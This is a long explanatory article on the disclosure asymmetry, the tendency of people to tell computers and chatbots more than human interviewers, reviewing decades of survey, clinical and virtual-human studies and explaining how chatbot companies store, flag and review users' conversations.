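# Why people disclose more to machines, and what that means for monitoring AI conversations

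## What counts as disclosure, and who can see a chat

Self-disclosure means telling another party personal information about oneself, especially information that could embarrass or harm the teller. Experiments going back to 1969 compare what people disclose to computers and to humans, and many find that people admit more to the computer. The disclosure asymmetry is the difference between what people tell a machine and what they tell a human in a comparable situation. For decades it mattered mainly to survey researchers and clinicians, who wanted candid answers. It now concerns anyone who uses a chatbot, a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language, because the companies that run chatbots store what people type. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, had 700 million users by August 2025.

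*From the 2026 survey*, a collection of written answers from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, includes an example of such a disclosure. One respondent to the American survey, held in May 2026, wanted an AI system to understand them better, so they told it some embarrassing things from childhood that nobody else had heard. The respondent would not repeat those things in the survey "because people are going to read this".

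*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports on a survey of 1,000 adults who use AI for personal or social purposes, a group that makes up 27 percent of American adults online. Of these users, 39 percent had told AI things they would not tell other people, while 31 percent had "complete" or "a lot" of trust that their chats were private. At least 8 percent therefore confided in AI without that level of trust. The 39 percent is a loose measure of secrecy, though, because some who answered yes went on to mention growing peppers or recipes for dishes they pretend to be good at, while others mentioned suicidal thoughts or sexual abuse.

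### From the screen to the server

Suppose the childhood confession went to ChatGPT, which 83 percent of the sample had used in the previous six months. When the user presses enter, the text travels over the internet to a server, where the model (a program trained on very large amounts of text) computes a reply. Companies commonly encrypt the text in transit and in storage, as Anthropic does for users of its chatbot Claude. This encryption prevents a stranger on the same network or a thief with a stolen disk from reading the text, but the company still has access because its software has to process the text to answer it.

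The server then saves what the user and the chatbot wrote as a conversation log, which the user sees as the chat history. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keeps this content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and around the world. Developers also use logs to train later models. King and colleagues read the privacy policies of six large American developers from May 2025 and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default, and that some keep the chats indefinitely.

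Software also checks the text for signs of danger or rule-breaking. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools: classifiers, which sort text into categories; reasoning models; blocklists; and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. The software marks a suspect conversation with an automated flag. Trained staff then read the flagged passage in context, and in a small number of cases the company notifies the police.

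A memory of childhood embarrassment would probably not be flagged as a safety concern. Someone at the company could still see it, because safety is only one reason for human review, in which an employee or contractor reads a conversation log. OpenAI lists four reasons: investigating abuse or a security incident, providing support that a user has asked for or fixing a fault, handling legal matters, and improving its models, unless the user has opted out of that last use. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers, including some contractors, read a subset of people's chats with its chatbot, Gemini. Google detaches a chat from the user's account before sending it to a contractor, which hides the account name but not a name or street that the user typed.

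By default, Anthropic's employees, by contrast, cannot open a conversation unless the user has agreed to share it as feedback or the company needs to enforce its usage policy. If users let the company train on their chats, a small number of staff involved in training also have access, after software has separated the text from the user's identity, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*.

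Deleting a chat removes it from the user's screen at once and from the company's systems later, with exceptions. OpenAI erases a deleted chat within 30 days unless it has already unlinked the text from the account or has to keep it for security or legal reasons. If a reviewer has read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets a limit of two years for conversations that its software has flagged as violations and seven years for the scores the software gave them. Chats in temporary modes are also stored, but for shorter periods. OpenAI may keep them for 30 days, and Google keeps them for 72 hours.

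Companies can use a stored chat log in four ways, and much confusion about privacy comes from failing to distinguish them. In automated flagging, software marks individual conversations that may break rules or signal danger. In aggregate analysis, software reports patterns across many conversations without showing any single one. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, for example, reports that 1.9 percent of messages concern relationships and personal reflection. In human review, an employee or contractor reads the log itself. In release to outsiders, the text leaves the company, whether through a court demand, disclosure to the police or a search engine listing. OpenAI, for example, let search engines index chats that users had shared and then, King and colleagues note, withdrew the feature after a public backlash.

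The survey respondent objected to people reading the story. Flagging and aggregate analysis do not by themselves show it to anyone, although people often start reading because of a flag.

### Measuring disclosure

To compare what people tell machines with what they tell humans, researchers first have to decide what counts as disclosure. The oldest method is to count admissions on a fixed list of questions. *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) combined 39 experiments on questionnaires and interviews. It classed a question as sensitive if it asked for something that casual acquaintances do not normally discuss, such as drug use, mental health or a criminal record.

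Free conversation has no fixed list of items, so observers rate how intimate it is. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) applies one scheme to chatbot messages, giving each message separate scores from 1 to 3 for information, thoughts and feelings. On the information scale, general advice about travel in India scores 1, the writer's age and job at a bakery score 2, and years of insomnia and several medications score 3.

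An easier method is to count words. *Alter egos alter engagement*, an experiment on chatbots and mental wellbeing, measures the amount of disclosure by word count and rates its depth separately. Researchers may also ask people how willing they would be to disclose something, without having them disclose it.

These measures can disagree even within one experiment. *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech* (Laban, George and colleagues, 2020) reports three laboratory experiments in Glasgow. Each participant answered scripted questions from a person, a small humanoid robot and a voice assistant. The researchers counted the words in each answer and asked participants to rate how much they had disclosed, from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages for the person and the robot. "Clear" marks a gap too large to be easily explained by chance.

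| Experiment | Participants | Words per answer, to person and to robot | Self-rated disclosure, to person and to robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 132 and 97 (unclear) | 3.76 and 3.30 (clear) |
| 2 | 27 | 89 and 46 (clear) | 4.12 and 3.87 (unclear) |
| 3 | 61 | 127 and 86 (clear) | 3.63 and 3.26 (clear) |

In the first experiment, people felt they had told the person more, but there was no clear difference in word counts. In the second, they spoke nearly twice as many words to the person but barely felt they had disclosed more. Some of this mismatch is noise. People vary so much in how talkative they are that 26 participants are too few to show whether a 35-word gap is real, and in the largest experiment the feelings and word counts agree. But the two also measure different things, since a long answer about hobbies contains more words than a one-line admission of an affair but discloses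 less. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025), which analyzes speech to the same three kinds of listener, reports no significant difference in the themes people talked about. All of these participants were answering fairly mild questions, and where there was a clear gap, they disclosed more to the human.

Stated willingness to disclose is an even less direct measure of behavior, because a person who predicts that they would tell a doctor about hearing voices has not yet had to do it.

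### More disclosure and truer disclosure

Researchers usually treat a higher count of admissions as more honest because of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good instead of true ones. Someone who drinks twenty glasses of wine a week may tell a nurse "about eight" but type "fifteen" into a computer, which is closer to the truth. Across a whole group, higher reports of drinking, debt or drug use are probably less affected by this bias.

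People can over-report as well as under-report, so the extra admissions they make to a machine may not all be true. Weisband and Kiesler point out that early computer questionnaires often prevented respondents from going back to change an answer, so some may have disclosed by accident what they would have crossed out on paper. People might also answer a machine carelessly, or play with it. Only an outside record, such as a blood test or a court file, can show whether the extra admissions are true, and most confessions have no such record.

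There is also direct evidence that people lie more to machines when they can earn money by lying. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) asked subjects to toss a coin ten times and report the results, and paid them two Swiss francs for each winning toss. The subjects tossed the coin in private, so nobody could check their reports. Those who reported to a person over an internet call claimed to have won about 54 percent of their tosses, while those who filled in an online form claimed just under 62 percent. Since a fair coin wins half the time, this implies that subjects reported about 8 percent of their losing tosses as wins on the call and 23 percent on the form.

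The result is consistent with the confession studies. Maréchal and colleagues suggest that people care less about what others think of them when no human receives the report. That concern makes people hide shameful facts, but it also keeps them from cheating. If talking to a machine weakens it, people would probably answer more frankly about drinking and less honestly about coin tosses. Whether people are more truthful with a machine therefore depends on what they stand to gain by lying. A user who tells a chatbot about a miscarriage has little to gain by inventing it, while an applicant may gain a lot by misreporting their health to an insurer's chatbot.

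### Effect size

Experiments use different questionnaires and scales, so researchers convert their results to a common unit called effect size, written d. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a person's score and their group's average.

Take a list of 20 embarrassing acts. People who answer on a computer admit to 9 on average, people who answer an interviewer admit to 7, and the standard deviation in both groups is 4. Then

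d = (9 − 7) / 4 = 0.5.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the computer group admits to more than about 69 percent of the interview group do. On a longer list with a standard deviation of 10, the same gap of two admissions would give a d of only 0.2, because the gap would be small compared with the ordinary differences between people. Weisband and Kiesler use a positive d to mean more disclosure to the computer and a negative d to mean less. Their averages across studies give more weight to larger studies, whose estimates are more precise.

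### Computer against what?

A value of d means little until one knows what the machine was up against, and the literature contains three different comparisons.

In the first comparison, people fill in the same form on a computer or on paper. Nobody asks the questions aloud in either case, so a difference in disclosure can come only from the medium, such as a feeling that typed answers disappear into the computer. The second compares a computer with a human interviewer in the room, which changes the listener but also the voice, gaze, pace and chance of a visible reaction. Weisband and Kiesler analyzed these two comparisons separately and found an effect about three times as large against interviewers as against paper. In the third, people type into a chat window in both conditions, and the only difference is whether they believe a human or a program is answering.

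*Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result depends on what the chatbot is compared with. The study asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ends with a question about seeing or hearing things that others do not. One group imagined a doctor in the room, another saw a text chat with a doctor, and a third saw the same chat under the name of a chatbot. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 for the doctor in person, 4.23 for the doctor by text and 3.85 for the chatbot. More than half of the 0.93 gap between the doctor in person and the chatbot arises when the doctor moves to text, and the remainder is small enough to be chance. Without the group that saw a doctor by text, the whole gap would have looked like an effect of the machine.

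However, participants in the middle group, who saw the human doctor's texts, mostly agreed that they had chatted with a "machine-based agent". They scored 5.12 out of 7, against 5.92 in the chatbot group. Many may have taken the doctor for a program, and if so, the experiment barely compared a human with a machine over text.

Maréchal and colleagues separated the effect of the channel from that of the listener more cleanly, though they studied cheating rather than confession. Subjects who typed their coin-toss results to a human reported winning 55.9 percent of the time, close to the figure for those who spoke to one. Subjects who spoke to an automated system that played the experimenters' recorded voices reported winning 60.1 percent of the time, close to the figure for those who used an online form. In that setting, whether the listener was human mattered more than whether subjects typed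 or spoke.

All three comparisons assume that the person would otherwise have told someone or filled something in. But the respondent with the childhood story had kept it from everyone, so the realistic alternative to telling the chatbot was saying nothing. No experiment of this design measures the difference between those two.

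## How much more people tell a computer than an interviewer

### The first computer interviews of patients

In 1965 the physician Warner Slack and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin programmed the LINC, a small laboratory computer, to interview patients about their allergies. Patients read questions on a screen and answered by pressing keys, and each answer determined the next question. *Cyber medicine* (Slack, 1998) describes the first trial, in which the patient was an older man recovering from a heart attack. He laughed at some of the program's comments and talked back to it aloud, sometimes praising it and sometimes criticizing it. Slack was sure the man would never have said such things to a doctor's face.

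Later patients told computers more serious things. Slack's *Patient-Computer Dialogue*, a review of 35 years of such programs, reports that patients gave the allergy program more relevant medical information than they had given their doctors. Patients in treatment for alcoholism found it easier to report heavy drinking to a computer than to a psychiatrist. In other studies, patients were more likely to tell a computer about impotence, being fired or attempting suicide. A computer interview found more HIV risk factors among potential blood donors than the Red Cross's standard questionnaires and interviews. Some patients said they wanted their doctor to know something but found it easier to say it through the machine. They expected a person to read their answers, and the computer let them avoid a conversation.

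Researchers also asked patients what they thought of being interviewed by a computer, as Slack and Van Cura did early on in *Patient reaction to computer-based medical interviewing* (1968). In 1973 the psychiatrist John Greist and colleagues described a computer interview for predicting suicide risk. Weisband and Kiesler cite this work as evidence that patients liked such interviews and answered them honestly. *Clinical Computer Applications in Mental Health* (Greist, Klein and colleagues, 1983) concluded that patients often preferred giving information to a computer, particularly on sensitive subjects. Some of the programs it reviewed let patients decide after the interview how others could use their answers, or delete the interview.

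The preference for computers could be strong among people in crisis. In *Responses of Parasuicides to a Computerized Interview*, Petrie and Abell (1994) questioned 150 patients hospitalized after harming themselves. About 52 percent preferred the computer interview, while 17 percent preferred a doctor. Patients with more suicidal thoughts, more hopelessness and lower self-esteem favored the computer more.

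But people can like a computer interview without disclosing more in it, and not everyone preferred the computer. When Slack's group asked patients to compare the computer with doctors, some said they preferred both, apparently to avoid hurting anyone's feelings. *Computerized and clinician assessment of depression and anxiety* (1994) reports on 256 people, most of them psychiatric outpatients, who felt about equally comfortable with a computer and a clinician but rated the clinician better at working out how they really felt.

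Patients did not always tell the computer more. *Psychiatrists and a computer as interrogators of patients with alcohol-related illnesses* (1977) describes 36 men on their first visits to an alcohol clinic. Each man had two interviews with psychiatrists and one with a computer, covering 72 points about drinking and its symptoms. The computer and the psychiatrists largely agreed, and their estimated error rates were very similar. In *Can a Computer Reliably Elicit an Alcohol History?* (1989), Bernadt, Daniels and colleagues had a computer and a nurse take the drinking histories of 102 patients, and a psychiatrist also interviewed some of them. The computer agreed with the nurse and the psychiatrist about as closely as those two agreed with each other. If patients had hidden much of their drinking from the humans but not from the computer, the computer's results should have differed more from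 the others.

### Combining 39 experiments

Many early studies came from the people who had built the programs, and some had no comparison group. Weisband and Kiesler excluded studies without one from their meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. The 39 experiments they kept date from 1969 to 1994 and contain 100 measures of disclosure. The table shows their main averages. The last column again converts each d into the percentage of the comparison group that the average computer respondent exceeds, where 50 percent means no difference.

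| Studies or comparison | Average d | Comparison group exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| All 39 studies | 0.33 | 63% |
| Without six outliers | 0.21 | 58% |
| Computer against face-to-face interview | 0.62 | 73% |
| Computer against paper form | 0.20 | 58% |
| Sensitive questions | 0.35 | 64% |
| Other questions | 0.16 | 56% |
| Studies from 1969–1982 | 0.63 | 74% |
| Studies from 1983–1986 | 0.28 | 61% |
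| Studies from 1987–1991 | 0.44 | 67% |

The overall average of 0.33 has a margin of error running from 0.28 to 0.39, so chance is a poor explanation for it. But the average is a poor guide to any particular study, because the results differed far more than chance alone would make them. When Weisband and Kiesler removed the six most extreme results, the other 33 were roughly consistent and the average fell to 0.21. On the list of 20 embarrassing acts in the earlier example, where the standard deviation was 4, an effect of 0.33 means about 1.3 extra admissions per person, and 0.21 means fewer than one.

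The computer's advantage in disclosure is 0.62 over interviewers but only 0.20 over paper forms, which also don't involve an interviewer. Most of the 0.62 therefore probably comes from removing the interviewer. This split is rough, because the two averages come mostly from different experiments with different questions and people. Only six of the 39 studies compared a computer with both an interviewer and a paper form.

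The effect was about twice as large for sensitive questions as for others, such as those about job satisfaction or consumer complaints. Social desirability bias would produce this pattern, since people have more reason to hide a conviction than a dislike of their job.

Medical and psychiatric patients also showed a larger effect than students or other adults. Weisband and Kiesler had predicted this because other people's decisions strongly affect patients' lives, so admitting something is riskier for them. They acknowledged other explanations, including that patients may know less about computers. The effect averaged 0.26 when people sat alone at the computer and 0.15 when others were present, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. Three studies of women averaged 0.47 and nine studies of men averaged 0.22, but three studies are too few to establish a difference between the sexes.

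### Why the effect shrank

The effect shrank over the years, though not steadily. It fell sharply in the mid-1980s, rose again, and was clearly smaller in the studies from 1992 to 1994 than in either the earliest period or the late 1980s. The earlier experiments asked more sensitive questions, which could partly explain the decline. Weisband and Kiesler checked this by looking at sensitive questions alone, and then at patients alone. The effect still varied with the year in both cases.

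The evidence is weak for another possible explanation, that people had learned what computers can do with information and become more careful. If that were so, students, who presumably knew more about computers than other adults, should have shown a smaller effect, but theirs was larger (0.29 against 0.16). Weisband and Kiesler also cite an earlier survey in which computer scientists disclosed even more on a computer than other people did.

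Weisband and Kiesler suggested that the screens may have mattered. Early programs made people type commands, while later ones displayed buttons and blanks much like those on a paper form, which may have reminded people that they were taking a test. Weisband and Kiesler could not check this because few researchers had described their screens in enough detail. If they are right, the decline happened because computer forms became more like paper ones, and it might not carry over to a chat window, which does not look like a form.

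### Computer against paper after 1990

Most later syntheses that compared computers with paper found only a small difference. A 1999 meta-analysis by Richman and colleagues examined social desirability bias, mainly on personality scales. A 2007 review by Tourangeau and Yan combined ten samples that mixed attitudes, personality and behavior. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, report that both found slight advantages for the computer, most of them too small to distinguish from chance. However, Richman and colleagues found less social desirability bias when people were completely alone.

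Gnambs and Kaspar limited their analysis to things people had done or suffered, such as taking drugs, having certain kinds of sex, shoplifting or being abused. In every study, participants were anonymous and read the questions and recorded their answers themselves, on a computer or on paper. The analysis covers 460 comparisons from 48 samples, with 125,672 participants in surveys run between 1991 and 2010.

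On average, the share of people who admitted a given behavior on a computer was 1.19 times the share who admitted it on paper, with a margin of error from about 1.1 to 1.3. If 10 percent of people admit on paper to using marijuana, for example, about 12 percent would admit it on a computer. That difference converts to a d of roughly 0.1 by a standard formula, about half of Weisband and Kiesler's figure for computers compared with paper.

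A difference of two percentage points would matter to a health agency estimating how many people use a drug, but it would not change how a doctor treats one patient. It is also smaller than the effect of removing an interviewer. Gnambs and Kaspar cite seven studies from Tourangeau and Yan's review in which reports of illegal drug use typically rose by a factor of 1.3 when people answered on their own instead of to an interviewer. In the same review, the computer-to-paper ratio was 1.08. This fits the older experiments, where most of the gain came from the interviewer's absence.

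The size of the effect depended on the subject. The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behavior and 1.17 for alcohol, tobacco and drugs. It was 1.14 for crime and 1.07 for being a victim of abuse or attempting suicide, which the analysis grouped together. The last two ratios could be due to chance.

Gnambs and Kaspar ranked the behaviors by sensitivity using a large American survey of teenagers, comparing how often respondents skipped each question with how often they said yes to it. The more sensitive the behavior, the more using a computer increased disclosure. Their model predicts a ratio of 1.63 for highly sensitive behaviors, such as using heroin or cocaine, and 1.43 for less sensitive ones, such as smoking or drinking. Sexual abuse was an exception, ranking among the most sensitive subjects but showing a much smaller effect than the model predicted. People may keep quiet about abuse for reasons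 that have little to do with wanting to look good, and using a computer might not remove those reasons.

Taking the survey alone rather than near other respondents made a larger difference. The model predicts a ratio of 1.61 for people who answered alone and 1.18 for people in a group, such as a class. Like the figures for sensitivity, these apply to American samples and conditions around 2008, which is why most of these figures are well above the overall average. Having a supervisor present made no clear difference, nor did adding a recorded voice that read the questions. People may worry more about a classmate who can see their screen than about a researcher who doesn't know them.

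The decline that Weisband and Kiesler had seen later partly reversed. In the American samples, the predicted ratio fell from 1.25 in 1995 to 1.08 in 2000, then rose to 1.19 in 2005. Gnambs and Kaspar suggest that computers lost their novelty in the 1990s and that the spread of web surveys might explain the later rise. They did not test either explanation, and the year accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation between samples.

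Gnambs and Kaspar also collected the few studies that had checked people's answers against outside records. In one, university records showed that students filling in a web survey concealed fewer bad grades than students on the telephone. In another, people's reports of their sexual behavior predicted infections better when a computer played recorded questions than when an interviewer asked them. In a third, biological tests showed that people reported drug use more accurately on a computer than on paper. So at least some of the extra admissions are true. However, they also cite research in which anonymity made people admit more but report less accurately.

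### A face on the screen

An interviewer has a face and a voice, and hears the answers. Two experiments tested how much the face matters by using virtual humans, which are animated on-screen characters that conduct a spoken interview.

*Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?* (2013) reports a laboratory experiment that assigned 235 respondents to four kinds of interview. Some met a human interviewer in person, some heard recorded questions from a computer that showed no face, and the rest saw one of two virtual humans, one with more facial movement than the other. The same interviewer supplied the voice for all four and the facial movements for both virtual humans, so the groups did not differ because one interviewer was friendlier than another.

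On most of the questions the researchers compared, people disclosed more to the faceless voice than to the human or either virtual human, even though the virtual humans were also computer programs. But the researchers compared only ten questions, which they had chosen because answers to the faceless voice already differed from answers to the human. Choosing questions this way tends to favor those on which the voice-only group happened to disclose more by chance, which would exaggerate its lead over the virtual humans too.

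Pickard and Roster (2020), in *Using computer automated systems to conduct personal interviews*, found a similar pattern with open-ended questions. They randomly assigned 158 students to be interviewed by a recorded voice without a face, a virtual human or a human interviewer. The students rated their own disclosure, and trained judges scored their answers. Disclosure was higher with the faceless voice than in the two groups that saw a face combined. It did not differ significantly between the virtual human and the human interviewer. Pickard and Roster concluded that the presence of a human face can be enough to inhibit disclosure, whether or not the face belongs to a real person.

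The evidence that a face lowers disclosure is stronger than the evidence that people disclose equally to a virtual human and a real one. The experiment had about 50 students in each group, so it would miss a difference of 0.33, the average in Weisband and Kiesler's analysis, more often than it would detect one. People may therefore still tell a virtual human somewhat more than a real interviewer.

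Earlier studies suggested that the type of image matters. Weisband and Kiesler describe an experiment by Sproull and colleagues in which a computer "counselor" asked questions either as text or through a talking face. People revealed less to the talking face and liked it less. In an unpublished study by Kiesler and two colleagues, a small picture of the interviewer on the screen did not inhibit people the way having the interviewer there in person did. A face that moves and talks seems to inhibit people more than a picture does, although none of these experiments compares the two directly.

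A voice seems to matter less, at least when it is recorded. Adding a recorded voice to a computer survey had no clear effect in Gnambs and Kaspar's analysis, and in both virtual-human experiments, the computers without a face also spoke their questions aloud.

Seeing an interviewer's face does not fully explain why people disclose less to interviewers, though. Chang and Krosnick (2010) randomly assigned people to answer questions on a computer or to speak with an interviewer over an intercom. Neither group saw a face, but answers on the computer still showed less social desirability bias. People may be more guarded when someone is listening, even if they cannot see that person. But only the intercom group spoke their answers aloud, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having a listener from the effect of speaking.

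### From questionnaires to free conversation

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions that a researcher or doctor wrote in advance. A respondent who ticks "yes" beside cocaine has admitted using it, but did not have to bring up the subject. In free conversation people decide what to mention, and a questionnaire cannot measure whether they would raise the same subject unprompted. Weisband and Kiesler excluded studies of free discussion by computer.

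Some evidence suggests that forms limited what people disclosed. Slack's group later built a computer health interview for hospital staff in Boston, and more than 3,200 employees completed it over nine years. About half said they had sometimes wanted to tell the computer more than it asked. The figure doesn't show whether what they wanted to add was embarrassing or whether they would have told a human the same thing.

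Pickard and Roster's experiment comes closer to conversation because the students answered in their own words. But the questions were the same for everyone, and the program did not build on what a student had just said.

An older experiment produced a less favorable result for the computer. In Slack and Slack (1977), *Talking to a computer about emotional problems*, 32 people each had one interview with a computer and one with a doctor. The computer program used their typed answers to identify which matters were important to them, then asked them to talk about those matters into a microphone. It could not understand speech, so it chose words of encouragement based only on whether someone was talking. People talked to it easily and about personally relevant things, but they spoke more words to the doctors, and some of what they told the doctors received higher ratings for content.

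The later Glasgow experiments also found that people spoke at greater length to a person than to a robot. These results are compatible with the questionnaire studies, because a computer may make it easier to admit a particular fact, while a doctor who understands the answer can ask about it and keep the person talking. The 1977 program could only encourage people to continue. Since a present-day chatbot can respond to what someone has just written, we can't use the questionnaire results or the 1977 experiment to predict how much people will tell it.

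The numbers are also hard to apply to people who use a chatbot account under their own name. Gnambs and Kaspar excluded every study that could link sensitive answers to a named person, because earlier research had indicated that people disclose more to computers only when they are anonymous. Their ratio of 1.19 therefore describes people who had been promised anonymity.

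## Why a machine listener lowers people's guard

In the questionnaire studies, most of the extra disclosure came from removing the interviewer. Without an interviewer, nobody else is in the room, nobody can react to an answer, and the answer may seem harder to trace. Researchers have proposed each of these changes as the reason people admit more. They have also proposed that people open up because they feel rapport with the machine, because it reveals something first, or because it seems safer than a person. These explanations predict more disclosure under different conditions, so experiments can partly separate them.

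### An empty room

People may disclose more to machines partly because no other person is physically present. If so, they should also disclose more to a person who is somewhere else, even when they know that person is listening. *An Experimental Test of Processes Underlying Self-Disclosure in Computer-Mediated Communication* (2009) reports a test of this with 81 pairs, each a man and a woman, who were randomly assigned to talk face to face, by text on a computer, or over a computer link that also let them see each other. The pairs who talked face to face disclosed less than those in either computer group, although the listener was human in all three.

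When people aren't in the same room, how they communicate may matter less. *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey* compares those five ways of interviewing people online and reports no systematic difference in how much they disclosed. One participant said it was much easier to open up to a stranger over chat than to talk to someone in person. This fits the experiment on pairs, but the study can't test it because it included no in-person interviews.

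Distance is not the whole explanation either. In Chang and Krosnick's intercom experiment, people who spoke to an interviewer they could not see still gave more self-flattering answers than people who answered on a computer.

### Fear of being judged

People may hold back because they expect the listener to think less of them. If so, they should disclose more whenever the listener cannot react on the spot, even if the listener is present. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) describes a survey technique in which an interviewer asks a question aloud, and the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though the interviewer is still in the room and they know that someone will eventually read the sheet.

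If fear of judgment holds people back, the most fearful should gain the most from a listener who seems unable to judge. *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure* cites research by Schouten and colleagues that fits this prediction. People with high social anxiety disclosed more in online conversations, and the lack of facial expressions and other nonverbal signals made this easier.

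Neither finding involves a machine that holds a conversation. To test whether people open up to such a machine because they are less afraid of being judged, researchers have to change only what people believe about the listener.

### The experiment with a hidden operator

Gratch and colleagues did this with a virtual human named Ellie, who interviewed people aloud as if they were being admitted to a clinic. Ellie began with easy questions, such as where the person was from, and moved on to symptoms, such as trouble sleeping. She ended on a happier subject, such as what the person was most proud of. Throughout, she nodded, asked follow-up questions and offered sympathy. Some questions were very personal. *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014) quotes one that asked people to name something they felt guilty about.

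Software ran Ellie for some participants, while for others a hidden operator in another room decided when she should speak, nod, sympathize or ask for more. Both versions drew on the same library of questions and responses, so they differed mainly in how well Ellie timed and chose her replies.

In a separate random assignment, the experimenters told each participant one of two stories about Ellie. In the first, she was an artificial intelligence that used equations to choose her responses. In the second, she was "like a puppet", and a colleague in another room would see and hear the participant and hold the conversation through her. Both stories promised anonymity, and every participant sat alone in the room. Some participants in each group were therefore wrong about whether they were talking to software or a human operator.

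After the interview, participants filled in questionnaires. One measured how much they had feared that the interviewer would think badly of them. Another measured impression management, the effort to look good to others, by how strongly they agreed with flattering statements about themselves. A third measured how easy they found the system to use. The table shows the average scores.

| Measure | Thought it was software | Thought it was a person | Really software | Really a person |
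|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a bad opinion | 16.54 | 18.61 | 17.95 | 17.19 |
| Impression management | 56.29 | 59.76 | 58.38 | 57.68 |
| Ease of use, out of 100 | 72.46 | 68.54 | 67.16 | 73.85 |

People who thought Ellie was software were less afraid and made less effort to look good (impression management) than people who thought she had an operator. If belief made no difference, gaps this large would turn up by chance about three times in a hundred for fear and five times in a hundred for impression management. The paper reports an effect size (d) of 0.37 for impression management and 0.75 for fear, but the fear figure looks like a mistake, because the averages and test result printed beside it imply about 0.39. With an effect of 0.39, about 65 percent of the people who thought Ellie had an operator were more afraid than the average person who thought she was software.

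Whether the operator or the software was really in control made no clear difference to people's fear or impression management. People can't be embarrassed by an observer they don't know about, so real control could matter only if the operator conducted a noticeably better interview. The operator did, since the software made more errors and people rated it as harder to use, but they were not clearly more guarded with it. The experiment had 57 people in the operator's sessions and 88 in the software's, so it could have missed a modest effect.

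The comparison is also limited because no participant talked to an ordinary human interviewer. Participants who heard the second story faced the same animated character as the others, plus an unseen stranger watching them on a screen. One of them complained of not even knowing the people in the other room and said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." The experiment therefore measures the effect of an unseen audience. A doctor whom a patient has known for years might inhibit them more or less than that audience would.

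As Gratch and colleagues acknowledge, questionnaires about fear also don't measure disclosure directly. A second article on the experiment, which the team published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, used more direct measures. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, an observer examined participants' answers to sensitive questions, such as how close they were to their family, and judged how willing they were to disclose. The observer judged people who believed that only the computer was listening to be more willing. Video of their faces also showed more intense sadness. Because an expression is harder to adjust than a questionnaire answer, the video suggests that the belief changed how people behaved during the interview as well as how they described it afterward. Neither measure shows whether their answers were true.

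### The people left out of the analysis

The team recruited 239 people, but the result for fear is based on 134 of them, or 56 percent. The team dropped 21 sessions because the operator had learned which story the participant had heard, which could have changed how the operator behaved. They also dropped everyone who afterward misidentified who had controlled Ellie. That left 154 people, 77 for each story, so about 64 must have failed this check. Another nine sessions were excluded because the software broke down, and 11 people did not complete the fear questionnaire.

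Dropping people who didn't believe the story is reasonable if the aim is to study belief, but it weakens the protection that random assignment gives. If wary people tend to suspect a hidden observer whatever an experimenter tells them, those told that Ellie was software would fail the check and be dropped, while those told about an operator would pass and stay. The operator group would then contain more wary people and show more fear, even if the story had changed nobody's feelings.

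Gratch and colleagues do not report how many people failed the check after each story, or what the results are when everyone is included. Both main results are barely statistically significant, so a small imbalance in who was excluded after each story could matter. The results are more believable because they agree with those from the envelope technique and from the coin-toss experiment of Maréchal and colleagues, where people also behaved differently depending on whether a human received their report.

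### Anonymity and rapport among soldiers

Anonymity differs from freedom from judgment because it protects people from having their answers traced back to them. A person may not mind what a stranger thinks of them and still worry that the answer will reach their employer. If that worry is the main obstacle, taking the name off a form should recover most of the missing answers, whether a person or a machine asks the questions.

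The American military is a good test case because soldiers returning from deployment fill in a health form that becomes part of their military record. Soldiers who admit to symptoms of post-traumatic stress may lose a posting or a security clearance. In an earlier study, Warner and colleagues found that soldiers who filled in the form anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms. However, the study compared the average for the 1,712 soldiers who volunteered to answer anonymously with the average for the whole group of 3,502, and soldiers with more symptoms may have been more likely to volunteer.

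Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, instead questioned the same soldiers in three ways: on the official form, on an anonymous copy of it, and in a conversation with a virtual human that was also designed to build rapport. The soldiers were members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan. Each time, they answered three questions about the main symptoms of post-traumatic stress: unwanted memories or nightmares, avoiding reminders, and being constantly on guard. Technical failures removed five of the 29 participants. The remaining 24 reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form (6 in total), 0.33 on the anonymous copy (8) and 0.79 to the virtual human (19).

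The jump in disclosure came between the anonymous form and the virtual human interview. If anonymity alone had caused it, it would have come between the two forms. The interview recorded each soldier's face and voice, so it was, if anything, less anonymous than a form with a code number on it. Lucas and colleagues attribute the jump to rapport.

Another possible cause is the wording of the questions. The question on the form was whether an experience had been so frightening, horrible or upsetting that it had given the soldier nightmares or unwanted thoughts in the past month. The virtual human asked the soldier to talk about any bad dreams, or any thoughts that kept returning. That question is looser and implies that there may be something to tell. Two coders then decided whether each spoken answer counted as a yes.

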